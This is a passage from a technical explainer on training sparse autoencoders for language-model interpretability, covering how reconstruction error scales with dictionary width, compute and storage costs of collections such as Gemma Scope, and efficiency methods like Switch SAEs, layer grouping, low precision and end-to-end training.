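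In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. The geometric measures also predicted blocks of layers left out of the fit better than smooth functions of depth did, which suggests that the relationship isn't just a result of curvature changing with depth. To separate the possible causes, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. A manifold's dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width, and SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

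The evidence from real models is more limited. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, so a constant term could be estimated at just six layers. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs also received less training relative to their size, which can make the error appear to level off early. Curvature is a plausible reason why widening the dictionary reduces the error slowly. Zaher and colleagues argue that it would leave some error even with unlimited latents, but this can't be literally true, because an unlimited dictionary could include a direction for every point on the curved surface.

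### Whether extra latents find new features

A wider SAE may have a lower error without finding more of the model's concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how the same power law can arise in two ways.

In the simple case, every feature is either on or off and needs one latent. An SAE with N latents learns the N most common features, so each added latent represents a new feature. The remaining error comes from the rarer features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), adding up the frequencies of the missing features gives an error proportional to N^(−a).

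Suppose that features are manifolds, and that the error on each falls as m^(−b) when m latents cover it. If b is smaller than a, it helps to keep adding latents to the common manifolds, so that each latent covers a smaller piece. The total error still falls as a power law, N^(−b), but the number of features found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, a dictionary ten times wider finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise simple features absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

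Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether this happens in real language models, but two of their results are mildly reassuring. First, although SAEs trained on hollow spheres kept using more latents, up to 10,000 or more in the higher dimensions, they stopped improving after about two latents per dimension when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The second setting is probably more realistic, because features that vary in intensity would vary in this way. Second, if SAEs used many latents to cover a manifold, many of those latents should have almost identical directions, but the Gemma Scope SAEs they checked had few like this.

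### Larger models, later layers and different sites

Gao and colleagues tested SAEs on a series of models built like GPT-4 and found that larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at k = 32. The exponent on width was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by less. They had expected large models to need many latents, because a model with broader abilities should represent more concepts. Holding k at 32 may add to the difficulty if larger models also use more features on each token.

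The effect of model size matters when comparing SAEs across a family of models. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents for every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If Gemma follows GPT-4's pattern, an SAE of a given width captures less of the 27-billion-parameter model than of the smaller ones. Variance explained may not show this, since it can rise with model size.

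Both the reconstruction error and the loss gap depend on the layer. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that normalised error rose with depth and then fell in the last two layers, but the loss gap was larger at later layers, including those two. In Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues found that error was highest around the middle layers and rose sharply again at the end, so one model's error profile can't be assumed to hold for another.

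An SAE can be applied to a layer's residual stream, MLP output or attention output. McDougall and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, as in Gemma 2, splicing an SAE into the residual stream raises the loss most, although the fraction of variance unexplained is similar at all three sites. Each MLP or attention block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so an error in its output raises the loss less. Suppose an MLP output has 5% of the variance of the residual stream, and an SAE at either site misses 20% of the variance there. The MLP SAE's error is then 1% of the residual stream's variance, compared with 20% for the residual stream SAE.

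A smaller loss gap at an MLP or attention block therefore doesn't mean that the SAE there is better. Its smaller scope is acceptable for studying what that block computes, but studying what the model represents at a certain depth still requires the residual stream.

### Why the lowest error is not the goal

The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe, with one active latent per token, would have perfect error and sparsity scores but would be useless. In a two-dimensional example, one axis stands for French text and the other for legal text, so a French contract activates both. An SAE with one latent for each concept reconstructs any mixture perfectly, using two latents when both are present. An SAE with 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle, can match any mixture using a single latent, with a squared error of less than 0.01%. It is sparser and almost as accurate,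 but its latents stand for particular ratios of French to legal text, and neither concept has a latent that is active whenever the concept is present. Infinitely many latents would reduce the error to zero but would not fix this.

Ordinary SAEs can move some way in this direction as they grow. In feature splitting, several more specialised latents in a wider SAE replace a single latent in a narrower one. Lieberum and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may favour latents for common combinations of features, since one such latent can replace two. They say it is unclear whether this makes SAEs more or less useful.

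Comparing error across widths is also slightly unfair, even at the same k. Identifying one latent takes 17 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 24 bits in one of 16.8 million, so a wider SAE can use more bits to describe each activation. Gao and colleagues therefore call it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs simply for the lowest error a compute budget allows.

In the same paper, wider dictionaries generally did better on tests of the latents themselves, such as whether a single latent could identify a known concept. Raising k also made single latents better at identifying known concepts, but it made latents harder to explain as patterns of tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and more active latents improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. Those scores measure each latent separately, so a dictionary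 full of clear but needlessly specific latents could score well.

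## What training costs, and how to reduce it

Widening the dictionary lowers reconstruction error but increases the compute needed to train an SAE. Training involves running the language model to get activations, storing the activations and reading them back, and updating the SAE. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) gives the total compute for a model with L layers as A + LT, where A is the compute for running the model over the training text and T is the compute for training one SAE. A appears once because a single run gives the activations at every layer, but T recurs for every combination of layer, site within the layer, dictionary width and sparsity level.

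### An estimate for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B

As a rule of thumb, running a network forwards takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training it takes 6, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and 26 layers. Reaching the middle layer takes about half of the parameters, so computing one activation takes roughly 2 × 1.3 billion = 2.6 billion operations. This estimate is slightly too high, because some of the parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, where the model only looks up a row.

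The activation has 2,304 entries. An SAE with m latents therefore has 2 × 2,304 × m parameters, ignoring the biases, and training it takes six times that many operations per token.

| Dictionary width | SAE parameters | Operations per token to train the SAE | Compared with producing the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 0.45 billion | 0.17 times |
| 65,536 | 302 million | 1.8 billion | 0.7 times |
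| 262,144 | 1.2 billion | 7.2 billion | 2.8 times |
| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 29 billion | 11 times |

Training a single SAE takes as much compute as running the language model when the SAE has about 94,000 latents, and more when the SAE is wider. At a million latents, the SAE has almost twice as many parameters as the whole of Gemma 2 2B.

Wide SAEs also train on more text. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 latents and 16 billion for those with a million. By the rule of thumb, the updates take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for the narrow SAE and 4.6 × 10²⁰ for the wide one, 256 times as many.

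Training Gemma 2 2B on about two trillion tokens took 3.1 × 10²² operations by the same rule. A single SAE with a million latents takes about 1.5% of that, which is feasible for a large laboratory. But a set covering 26 layers, three sites per layer and five sparsity levels has 390 SAEs. Training them all would take almost six times as much compute as training the model if each had a million latents, and about 2% as much if each had 16,384. Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent SAEs at only three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and only on the residual stream.

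All these figures assume training on reconstruction error. Using a loss based on the model's output instead would add a forward and backward pass through the later layers for every token.

### Why Google stored the activations

An activation takes up far more space than the token it came from. One with 2,304 entries of 32 bits each takes up 9.2 kilobytes, so the activations from 4 billion tokens take up 37 terabytes for one site at one layer. Gemma 2 9B has larger activations, and Lieberum and colleagues needed about 110 terabytes per site and layer to store those from 8 billion tokens. The whole project needed about 22.5 petabytes.

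Storing activations was still much cheaper than rerunning the language model for each SAE. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeating this for each of a thousand SAEs would take 1.4 × 10²³, or about half that if each run stopped at the layer it needed. Even the lower figure is about as much compute as the entire project used.

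Training all the SAEs at once on a single stream of fresh activations avoids both costs, but it requires choosing every setting in advance, and Lieberum and colleagues wanted to adjust the sparsity and retrain at will. They recommend generating activations on the fly when disk space is short, the disks are slow, or the settings are already known.

Reading the data back from disk can also be a bottleneck, because an SAE has so few layers that each training step is very short. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations. At that speed it can process 8 billion in about a day, but only if the disks supply more than a gibibyte every second. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up shared servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to all the SAEs training on that site. If an SAE fell behind, it could train on the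 batches it had missed when the servers went through the data again. As a result, different SAEs trained on the data in different orders, which the researchers considered a minor drawback given the gain in speed.

### What three large collections cost

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, with over 30 million latents in the main set. Lieberum and colleagues say that producing it took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In their announcement, they put the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the labels that model learned from.

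The two figures agree if training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) then took 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B, trained on about 8 trillion tokens, took 4.3 × 10²³, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². Running Gemma 2 9B once over 16 billion tokens would take less than half a percent of either total, so when many SAEs share the stored activations, almost all the compute goes into updating the SAEs.

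For Gemma Scope 2, Google reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the original, and training more than a trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents at three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and million-latent SAEs at four layers of each model. They also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They then briefly fine-tuned a few of the SAEs on the model's predictions.

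Smaller teams have to be more selective. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a collection that Alibaba researchers trained on 14 Nvidia H20 processors, for versions of the company's Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions. Their training data was 90% of a sample of 10 billion tokens of educational web text. For the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models they covered every layer at three sites, but for the 8-billion-parameter model they covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers. (Qwen-Scope, another 2026 collection for the Qwen3 family, is a separate project.)

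He and colleagues trained 336 SAEs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, covering its 28 layers at two widths and two sparsity levels. If each SAE trained once on all 9 billion tokens, the updates took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of the Gemma Scope total. The wider SAEs weren't always worth the extra compute. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity.

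### Why wider dictionaries need more tokens

With TopK, a token mainly trains the k latents that are active on it. If k stays fixed, each latent in a wider dictionary has fewer tokens to learn from on average. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at a time, gives each latent an average of 7.8 million active tokens over 4 billion tokens of training. With a million latents, each gets only about 490,000, even over 16 billion tokens. The added latents also tend to represent rarer features, which take more text to encounter. Gao and colleagues also found that the largest workable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the dictionary width, which slows training further.

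"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving grows as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Since the compute per token is proportional to n, the total compute to train an SAE on GPT-4 grows as about n^1.65, so doubling n roughly triples it. Going from 16,384 latents to a million takes about 15 times as many tokens and 950 times as much compute.

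By that standard, Gemma Scope's fourfold increase in tokens for its widest SAEs was far too small, although the exponent for Gemma may differ. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE also stopped short of convergence, after 40 billion tokens, and latents matching known concepts began to appear only after about 10 billion. Tokens can't keep growing more slowly than latents indefinitely, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

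Training to convergence isn't always the best use of compute. Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs to convergence and others to the lowest error each compute budget allowed, and they suggest that a practical budget would lie between the two. Stopping early saves compute, but it makes SAEs of different widths hard to compare, because the wider ones are further from convergence.

### Dead latents

The encoder calculates a value for every latent on every token, even for dead latents, which never fire. If 90% of an SAE's million latents are dead, it has 100,000 useful latents but takes nearly as much compute to train as if all million were alive. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

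The extra loss term they use to revive dead latents adds comparatively little compute. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. On each token, the term trains only the dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512. The encoder has already calculated these values, so the term adds only about 10% to the compute.

The remedy puts a rough limit on how rare a feature the SAE can represent. A latent for a concept that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens would keep counting as dead, and the extra loss term would keep training it to represent other content.

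### Sparse kernels

Most of the arithmetic in an ordinary training step is multiplication by zero. If 32 latents are active out of a million, only 32 of the decoder's columns affect its output, but a standard matrix multiplication uses all one million.

Gao and colleagues wrote kernels, which are low-level programs for a graphics processor, that skip the inactive latents. Five of the six main computations in a training step can take advantage of this sparsity. The sixth, the encoder's forward pass, has to calculate every latent's value to find the largest. In theory, the kernels can therefore reduce computation by up to a factor of six. For the million-latent SAE in the Gemma estimate, the computation per token could fall from 29 billion operations to just under 5 billion. Gao and colleagues say that at the largest widths, a naive implementation can be ten times slower than their full system,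 which also includes other optimisations.

The only drawback of sparse kernels is the engineering effort, since they don't change what the SAE learns. But memory is still a problem. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a million latents, the encoder's values take up 16 gibibytes at 32 bits each, not counting the weights. OpenAI split the work 512 ways for the 16-million-latent SAE.

### Switch SAEs

A Switch SAE avoids running most of the encoder. It divides the dictionary among N smaller SAEs called experts (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*). A small network called a router gives each expert a probability based on the activation, and only the expert with the highest probability processes that activation. Multiplying the expert's output by its probability lets training adjust the router, and an additional loss term penalizes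 uneven use of the experts.

Training takes about 6 × 2Md/N operations per token, where M is the total number of latents, d is the number of entries in the activation and N is the number of experts. The router adds a negligible amount. With 64 experts, a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B would take about the same compute per token as an ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents. This saving applies to the encoder's forward pass, so it can be combined with sparse kernels.

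Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens and 32 active latents. Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, measured in operations. The time saved depends on the hardware. All the experts still need memory, though each can be placed on its own processor.

The drawback of a Switch SAE is that it needs more latents to reach a given error. If one expert handles legal text and another handles recipes, each needs its own latent for French, which appears in both. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the latents had another latent pointing in almost the same direction, compared with practically none in a TopK SAE. This duplication also makes the dictionary harder to use, since deleting or amplifying one latent for a concept would leave its copies unchanged. Mudide and colleagues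 did not test such interventions.

At equal width, quality on the residual stream drops only slightly. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, variance explained fell from 96.1% to 95.5%, and loss recovered fell from 99.1% to 98.9%. Loss recovered is measured against zeroed activations, so even a drop of 0.2 points means the remaining gap in loss grew by about a fifth. Results were much worse on MLP and attention outputs. On the MLP output at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, loss recovered fell from 88.8% to 70.1%.

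Switch SAEs therefore make most sense for very wide dictionaries on the residual stream, where the encoder uses most of the training compute. Mudide and colleagues also found that the disadvantage of Switch SAEs at equal width shrank as the dictionaries grew.

### Sharing an SAE between layers

Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. Ghilardi and colleagues therefore trained one SAE for each group of layers instead of one for each layer. For each token, the SAE trains on the activation from one randomly chosen layer in its group. If collecting activations takes A compute and training one SAE takes T, this reduces the total for a model with L layers from A + LT to A + GT, where G is the number of groups.

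To form the groups, they measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then merged the most similar layers step by step. They used the fewest groups that kept the largest angle within each group, averaged across groups, below a set threshold, beyond which the error rose more quickly. The last layer of each model was too different from the rest and needed its own SAE.

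| Model | Groups | Compute saved | Rise in loss, grouped SAEs | Rise in loss, smaller SAE per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 42.5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 53.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 53.7% | 6.4% | 8.1% |

The rises in loss are percentages of the original model's loss. With grouping, they were about 0.6 percentage points higher than with a full-sized SAE for every layer, which made the loss gap roughly a tenth larger. The last column shows the results of training a narrower SAE for every layer on the same reduced budget, which did worse than grouping on all three models. Choosing the groups carefully seems to matter less than sharing SAEs between layers. Groups of equal size did only slightly worse on the two larger models, and on Pythia-160M they gave a smaller rise in loss, 5.4%.

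Grouping layers also leaves fewer latents to label, and labelling can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model does it. In automated tests, the shared latents were about as interpretable as ordinary ones. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only small models from one family, and a shared SAE may be poorly suited to studying how neighbouring layers differ. Lamsiyah and colleagues say researchers still need to establish what structure such methods preserve across layers.

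Starting from a finished SAE can also reduce the compute needed for training. Ghilardi and colleagues cite their earlier finding that SAEs can transfer between layers of the same model, in either direction. McDougall and colleagues initialized SAEs for the Gemma 3 chat models from those for the base models, and found that training converged faster. Sometimes further training may be unnecessary. The SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 9B base model worked almost as well on the chat model.

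### Training in low precision

Memory often limits the width of an SAE. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At 32 bits each, the weights and averages of a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B take up 54 gibibytes. The gradients and the values the encoder computes need additional memory, and an Nvidia H100 processor has only about 79 gibibytes available.

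*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire of the interpretability company Goodfire, tests storing the weights in 16 bits and the running averages in 8, which reduces the 54 gibibytes to 18. At 262,144 latents, this reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.4 times faster.

Recomputation roughly halved memory use again. It works through the latents in blocks and recalculates large intermediate results when they are needed instead of storing them, which made each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. With both methods, a million-latent SAE could train on a single H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 seconds per 4,096 tokens. At that rate, the 16 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used would take about 35 days. The test ran for only 200 steps, so it shows that such an SAE fits in memory but not whether it would work well once trained.

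Low precision did almost no measurable harm on ordinary text. Across 113 classification tasks, SAEs with 8-bit averages scored within the range of full-precision SAEs trained from different random seeds. Low precision did worsen the reconstruction of rare, very large activations. On the first token of each sequence, which was deliberately excluded from training, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE.

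Stochastic rounding removed most of this damage. Ordinary rounding to whole numbers always turns 3.2 into 3, so small updates can disappear every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 four times out of five and into 4 the rest of the time, so the result is correct on average. It reduced the error on first tokens to about twice the full-precision level and added only 1.6% to the time per step.

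With every other setting the same, switching from full-precision to 8-bit averages raised the mean number of active latents in JumpReLU SAEs from 17 to 70, and adding stochastic rounding raised it to 86. The updates to the thresholds were so small that rounding erased them. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely fixed this in one short run, and it takes hardly any memory because each latent has only one threshold.

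These results cover one layer each of two small models. There, low precision with stochastic rounding does little harm to an SAE used to study ordinary text. Anyone who splices the SAE into every position of a sequence should check the first token separately, because later tokens can depend heavily on it.

### Expander SAEs

An expander SAE has fewer learned parameters than a standard SAE with the same number of latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* restricts each latent's direction to a few entries of the activation, chosen at random before training, and the direction is zero in all other entries. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so it adds only its biases.

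For Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, an ordinary decoder with 16,384 latents has 33.6 million values. Keeping only seven entries per latent reduces this to 114,688, or 293 times fewer. At layer 12, this lowered loss recovered from 98.3% to 82.8%, so the share of the loss left unrecovered grew tenfold, from 1.7% to 17.2%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes this result as retaining 84% of the ordinary SAE's score. With 102 entries per latent, the decoder has 20 times fewer values than the ordinary one, and the unrecovered share was still about five times as large as the ordinary SAE's.

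An ordinary SAE with the same number of learned values, but fewer latents, did better than the expander SAE on the larger models. At the 102-entry setting on the same layer of Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary SAE with 816 latents recovered 94.5% of the loss, compared with 91.9% for the expander SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 87.3% and 75.8%. Choosing the active latents with a slower search algorithm narrowed these gaps, and at 30 entries per latent it almost closed them. However, the small ordinary SAE has fewer latents than the activation has entries, so it lacks the wide dictionary that is meant to undo superposition.

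Very sparse directions were also harder to interpret. For Pythia-70M, two language models rated the coherence of latents on a scale from 1 to 5. Latents whose directions had seven nonzero entries averaged 2.8, compared with 3.6 for those of an ordinary SAE. Latents with 200 nonzero entries scored as well as the ordinary ones.

The demonstrated saving from expander SAEs is mainly in storage. On Pythia-70M, the file shrank from about 16 megabytes to a quarter of a megabyte, but training still took one full pass, and the experiments used only 200,000 training tokens. They might help with distributing large collections, but there is little evidence yet that they make wide dictionaries take less compute to train.

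### Why dictionaries that span layers cost so much more

A feature can persist through many layers, so separate SAEs may learn it again at each one. Multi-layer dictionaries are designed to represent it once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Crosscoders also share latents across layers, but they reconstruct the activations themselves.

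Each latent therefore needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. In a 26-layer model with the same number of latents at each layer, those at the first layer need 26 sets of directions, those at the second need 25, and so on, for a total of 26 × 27 / 2 = 351. Separate SAEs would need 26. Including the encoders, the multi-layer dictionary has about seven times as many parameters as the separate SAEs combined. Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of latents and roughly doubles the number of layers each one writes to, so the number of decoder directions grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

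McDougall and colleagues used a variant of the sparse kernels so that computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the team also had to split the decoder across many devices. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders for all five models, but each crosscoder covers only four layers.

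To shorten training, they built the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer SAEs that were already trained. Joining the SAEs together produced many copies of the same concept, so they selected latents layer by layer, and each time they selected one, they ruled out the most similar latents at later layers. The combined dictionary started with many active latents per token, and they lowered the target number to the intended level over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions at the end of training were still fairly similar to the initial ones, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened during single-layer training, which takes less compute.

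## Training the autoencoder on the model's output

Widening the dictionary and activating more latents both reduce the loss gap by reproducing more of the activation. Another approach is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions, so that its latents represent the parts of the activation the model uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) calls this end-to-end training. In a small model, it more than halved the loss gap at equal sparsity, but it takes more compute and makes it harder to tell whether the latents describe the original model.

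### What reconstruction error rewards

Reconstruction error doesn't depend on which directions the model uses, so an SAE can use latents to represent content that is large but has little effect on the model's output. In the earlier worked example, d₁ at a strength of 2 accounts for 4 of the activation's squared length of 5.25. Even if the first entry of the activation had no effect on later layers, an SAE with two active latents would still use one for d₁, because leaving it out would cause most of the possible error.

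Braun and colleagues found that in the residual stream before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the direction along which the activations vary most has little effect on the model's output at tokens after the first. This direction is almost exactly that of the very large activations at the first token. When they replaced the component along it at later tokens with one from a different text, the model's output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the 30 with the most variance. The ordinary SAE still reproduced this component accurately at those tokens. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction, while an SAE trained on the model's output had only two.

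*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that, in models trained on formal languages, most latents from standard SAE training had no causal effect on the models' computations.

### The two losses and a training step

Let p be the original model's next-token probabilities and p̂ the probabilities with the SAE spliced in. The end-to-end loss is

KL divergence between p̂ and p + φ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

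The second term is the usual L1 penalty on the latents' strengths, where φ is a sparsity setting λ divided by the number of entries in the activation. The loss doesn't include reconstruction error, so the SAE can leave out anything that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

The second version, which we can call the downstream loss, adds a term for the later layers. If the SAE is at layer l of a model with L layers, the term is

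(β / (L − l)) × the sum of ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖² over the later layers k

Here xₖ is the original activation at layer k, x̂ₖ is the activation at that layer when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and β sets the weight of the term. The loss still leaves out the error at the SAE's own layer, so that the SAE can drop content that no later layer uses.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a passage and keep its next-token probabilities. For the downstream loss, keep the activations at the later layers too.
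2. Pass the activation of each token at layer l through the SAE to get a copy.
3. Splice in the copies and run the remaining layers, which gives a second set of probabilities and later activations.
4. Calculate the loss from the two runs and the strengths of the latents.
5. Work backwards through the later layers to find how each SAE weight affected the loss, then adjust only the SAE. The language model's weights stay fixed.

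*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses the same two runs of the model to train TopK SAEs on KL divergence alone as a baseline.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 initial latents, or 60 for each of the activation's 768 entries. Each SAE saw 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, about 410 million tokens in all. They varied the sparsity penalty and picked three SAEs with similar loss gaps for close comparison:

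| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE degraded the language model's performance as much as the ordinary SAE did, but with only 40% as many latents active per token. The downstream SAE needed somewhat more active latents than the end-to-end SAE, but had the fewest live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

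At equal L0, both new losses gave a gap less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's, averaged over L0 values from 50 to 300. Individual SAEs with roughly matching sparsity show that the advantage depends on the layer:

| Layer | Reconstruction: gap (L0) | End-to-end: gap (L0) | Downstream: gap (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
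| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 10 the end-to-end gap was still 65% of the ordinary one, though with fewer active latents.

Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or widening its dictionary to 76,800 latents brought no noticeable improvement, so extra compute does not explain the difference. But the ordinary SAEs used an L1 penalty, and end-to-end training has less of an advantage over newer designs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) compared the two kinds of training using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. With 160 active latents, training on reconstruction error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better. Karvonen's end-to-end loss combined KL divergence with reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so it does not exactly match either loss above. Still, the result suggests that end-to-end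 training helps most when few latents are active.

### Whether the SAE takes a different route

An SAE trained only to match the model's output can do so through a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Suppose the original model predicts "Paris" by having a later attention block look up the country mentioned earlier. The SAE could instead write a direction that some later MLP block happens to turn into "Paris". The latent would then give a false account of how the original model makes the prediction. Freezing the later layers doesn't prevent this, because they can respond to inputs they would never normally receive.

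Braun and colleagues found signs that this happens. Although the end-to-end SAE's loss gap matched the ordinary SAE's, its errors at every later layer were much larger. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, though their loss gaps and sparsity were similar. If many sets of latents produce the same output, we can't tell from the output alone which set corresponds to what the model does.

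Part of the later-layer error is a difference in scale. The end-to-end SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the length of the original activations, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each block processes it, so the SAE can lower its L1 penalty by shrinking its output without losing much accuracy. But the later blocks then add outputs of roughly normal size to a residual stream that is much too small, so those outputs make up a larger share of the stream than they should. Rescaling the activations before comparing them reduced the errors considerably but left the overall pattern the same.

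Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents from these layer 6 SAEs by adding each latent's direction to activations where that latent was inactive. At similar L0, the plain end-to-end latents had the weakest effect on the output, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end latents to have the strongest. Downstream latents had less effect than ordinary latents when the additions were small, and nearly the same effect when they were large. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end latents are spread too evenly over all directions, including those that the model's own activations rarely use. They also note that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at a given L0.

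Braun and colleagues' comparison points to a problem with the end-to-end loss, because they used the same amount of data for all three losses, and the ordinary and downstream SAEs learned similar latents from one seed to the next. Instability between seeds would be weaker evidence without that comparison. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even when ordinary SAEs learn fairly stable dictionaries, the latents active on a given input often differ between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that different runs learn the same features more reliably with more data, although SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already behave much like those trained on 500 million.

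Training with the downstream loss fixes much of this. The layer 6 SAE trained this way had errors in the later layers extremely close to the ordinary SAE's, with only about half as many active latents. Its latents also resembled the ordinary SAE's more closely than the end-to-end SAE's did, although one group pointed in very different directions.

Matching the later activations only partly solves the problem. Squared distance rewards the SAE for copying whatever is large, as in ordinary SAE training, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back less important features. An ordinary SAE also changes the later activations, so matching them equally well does not prove that the model computes its output in the original way. The weight on the later layers, β, also needs tuning. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and said they had not explored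 the choice much.

Training on internal activations alone can fail in the opposite way. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) removed an extra loss term meant to make the replacement components' outputs work with the model's later layers. The internal errors stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose, especially when the replacement covered the last layers. The downstream loss is therefore a better choice than KL divergence alone for studying how a model computes something.

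### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The loss gap and KL divergence were used to check SAEs trained on a different objective. End-to-end training makes KL divergence the target, so a low value may no longer show that the SAE has found the model's features.

Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. This is a good reason to care about KL divergence, but a low value is evidence only that the model's output is preserved. Testing on new text can detect whether the autoencoder has memorised the training passages, but not whether its reconstructions lead to the same output through different computations in later layers, because those computations could work equally well on new text.

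The measure was already weak before anyone trained SAEs on it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs had similar loss and KL divergence to fully trained ones, so an SAE can have a small gap without having learned a dictionary of meaningful directions.

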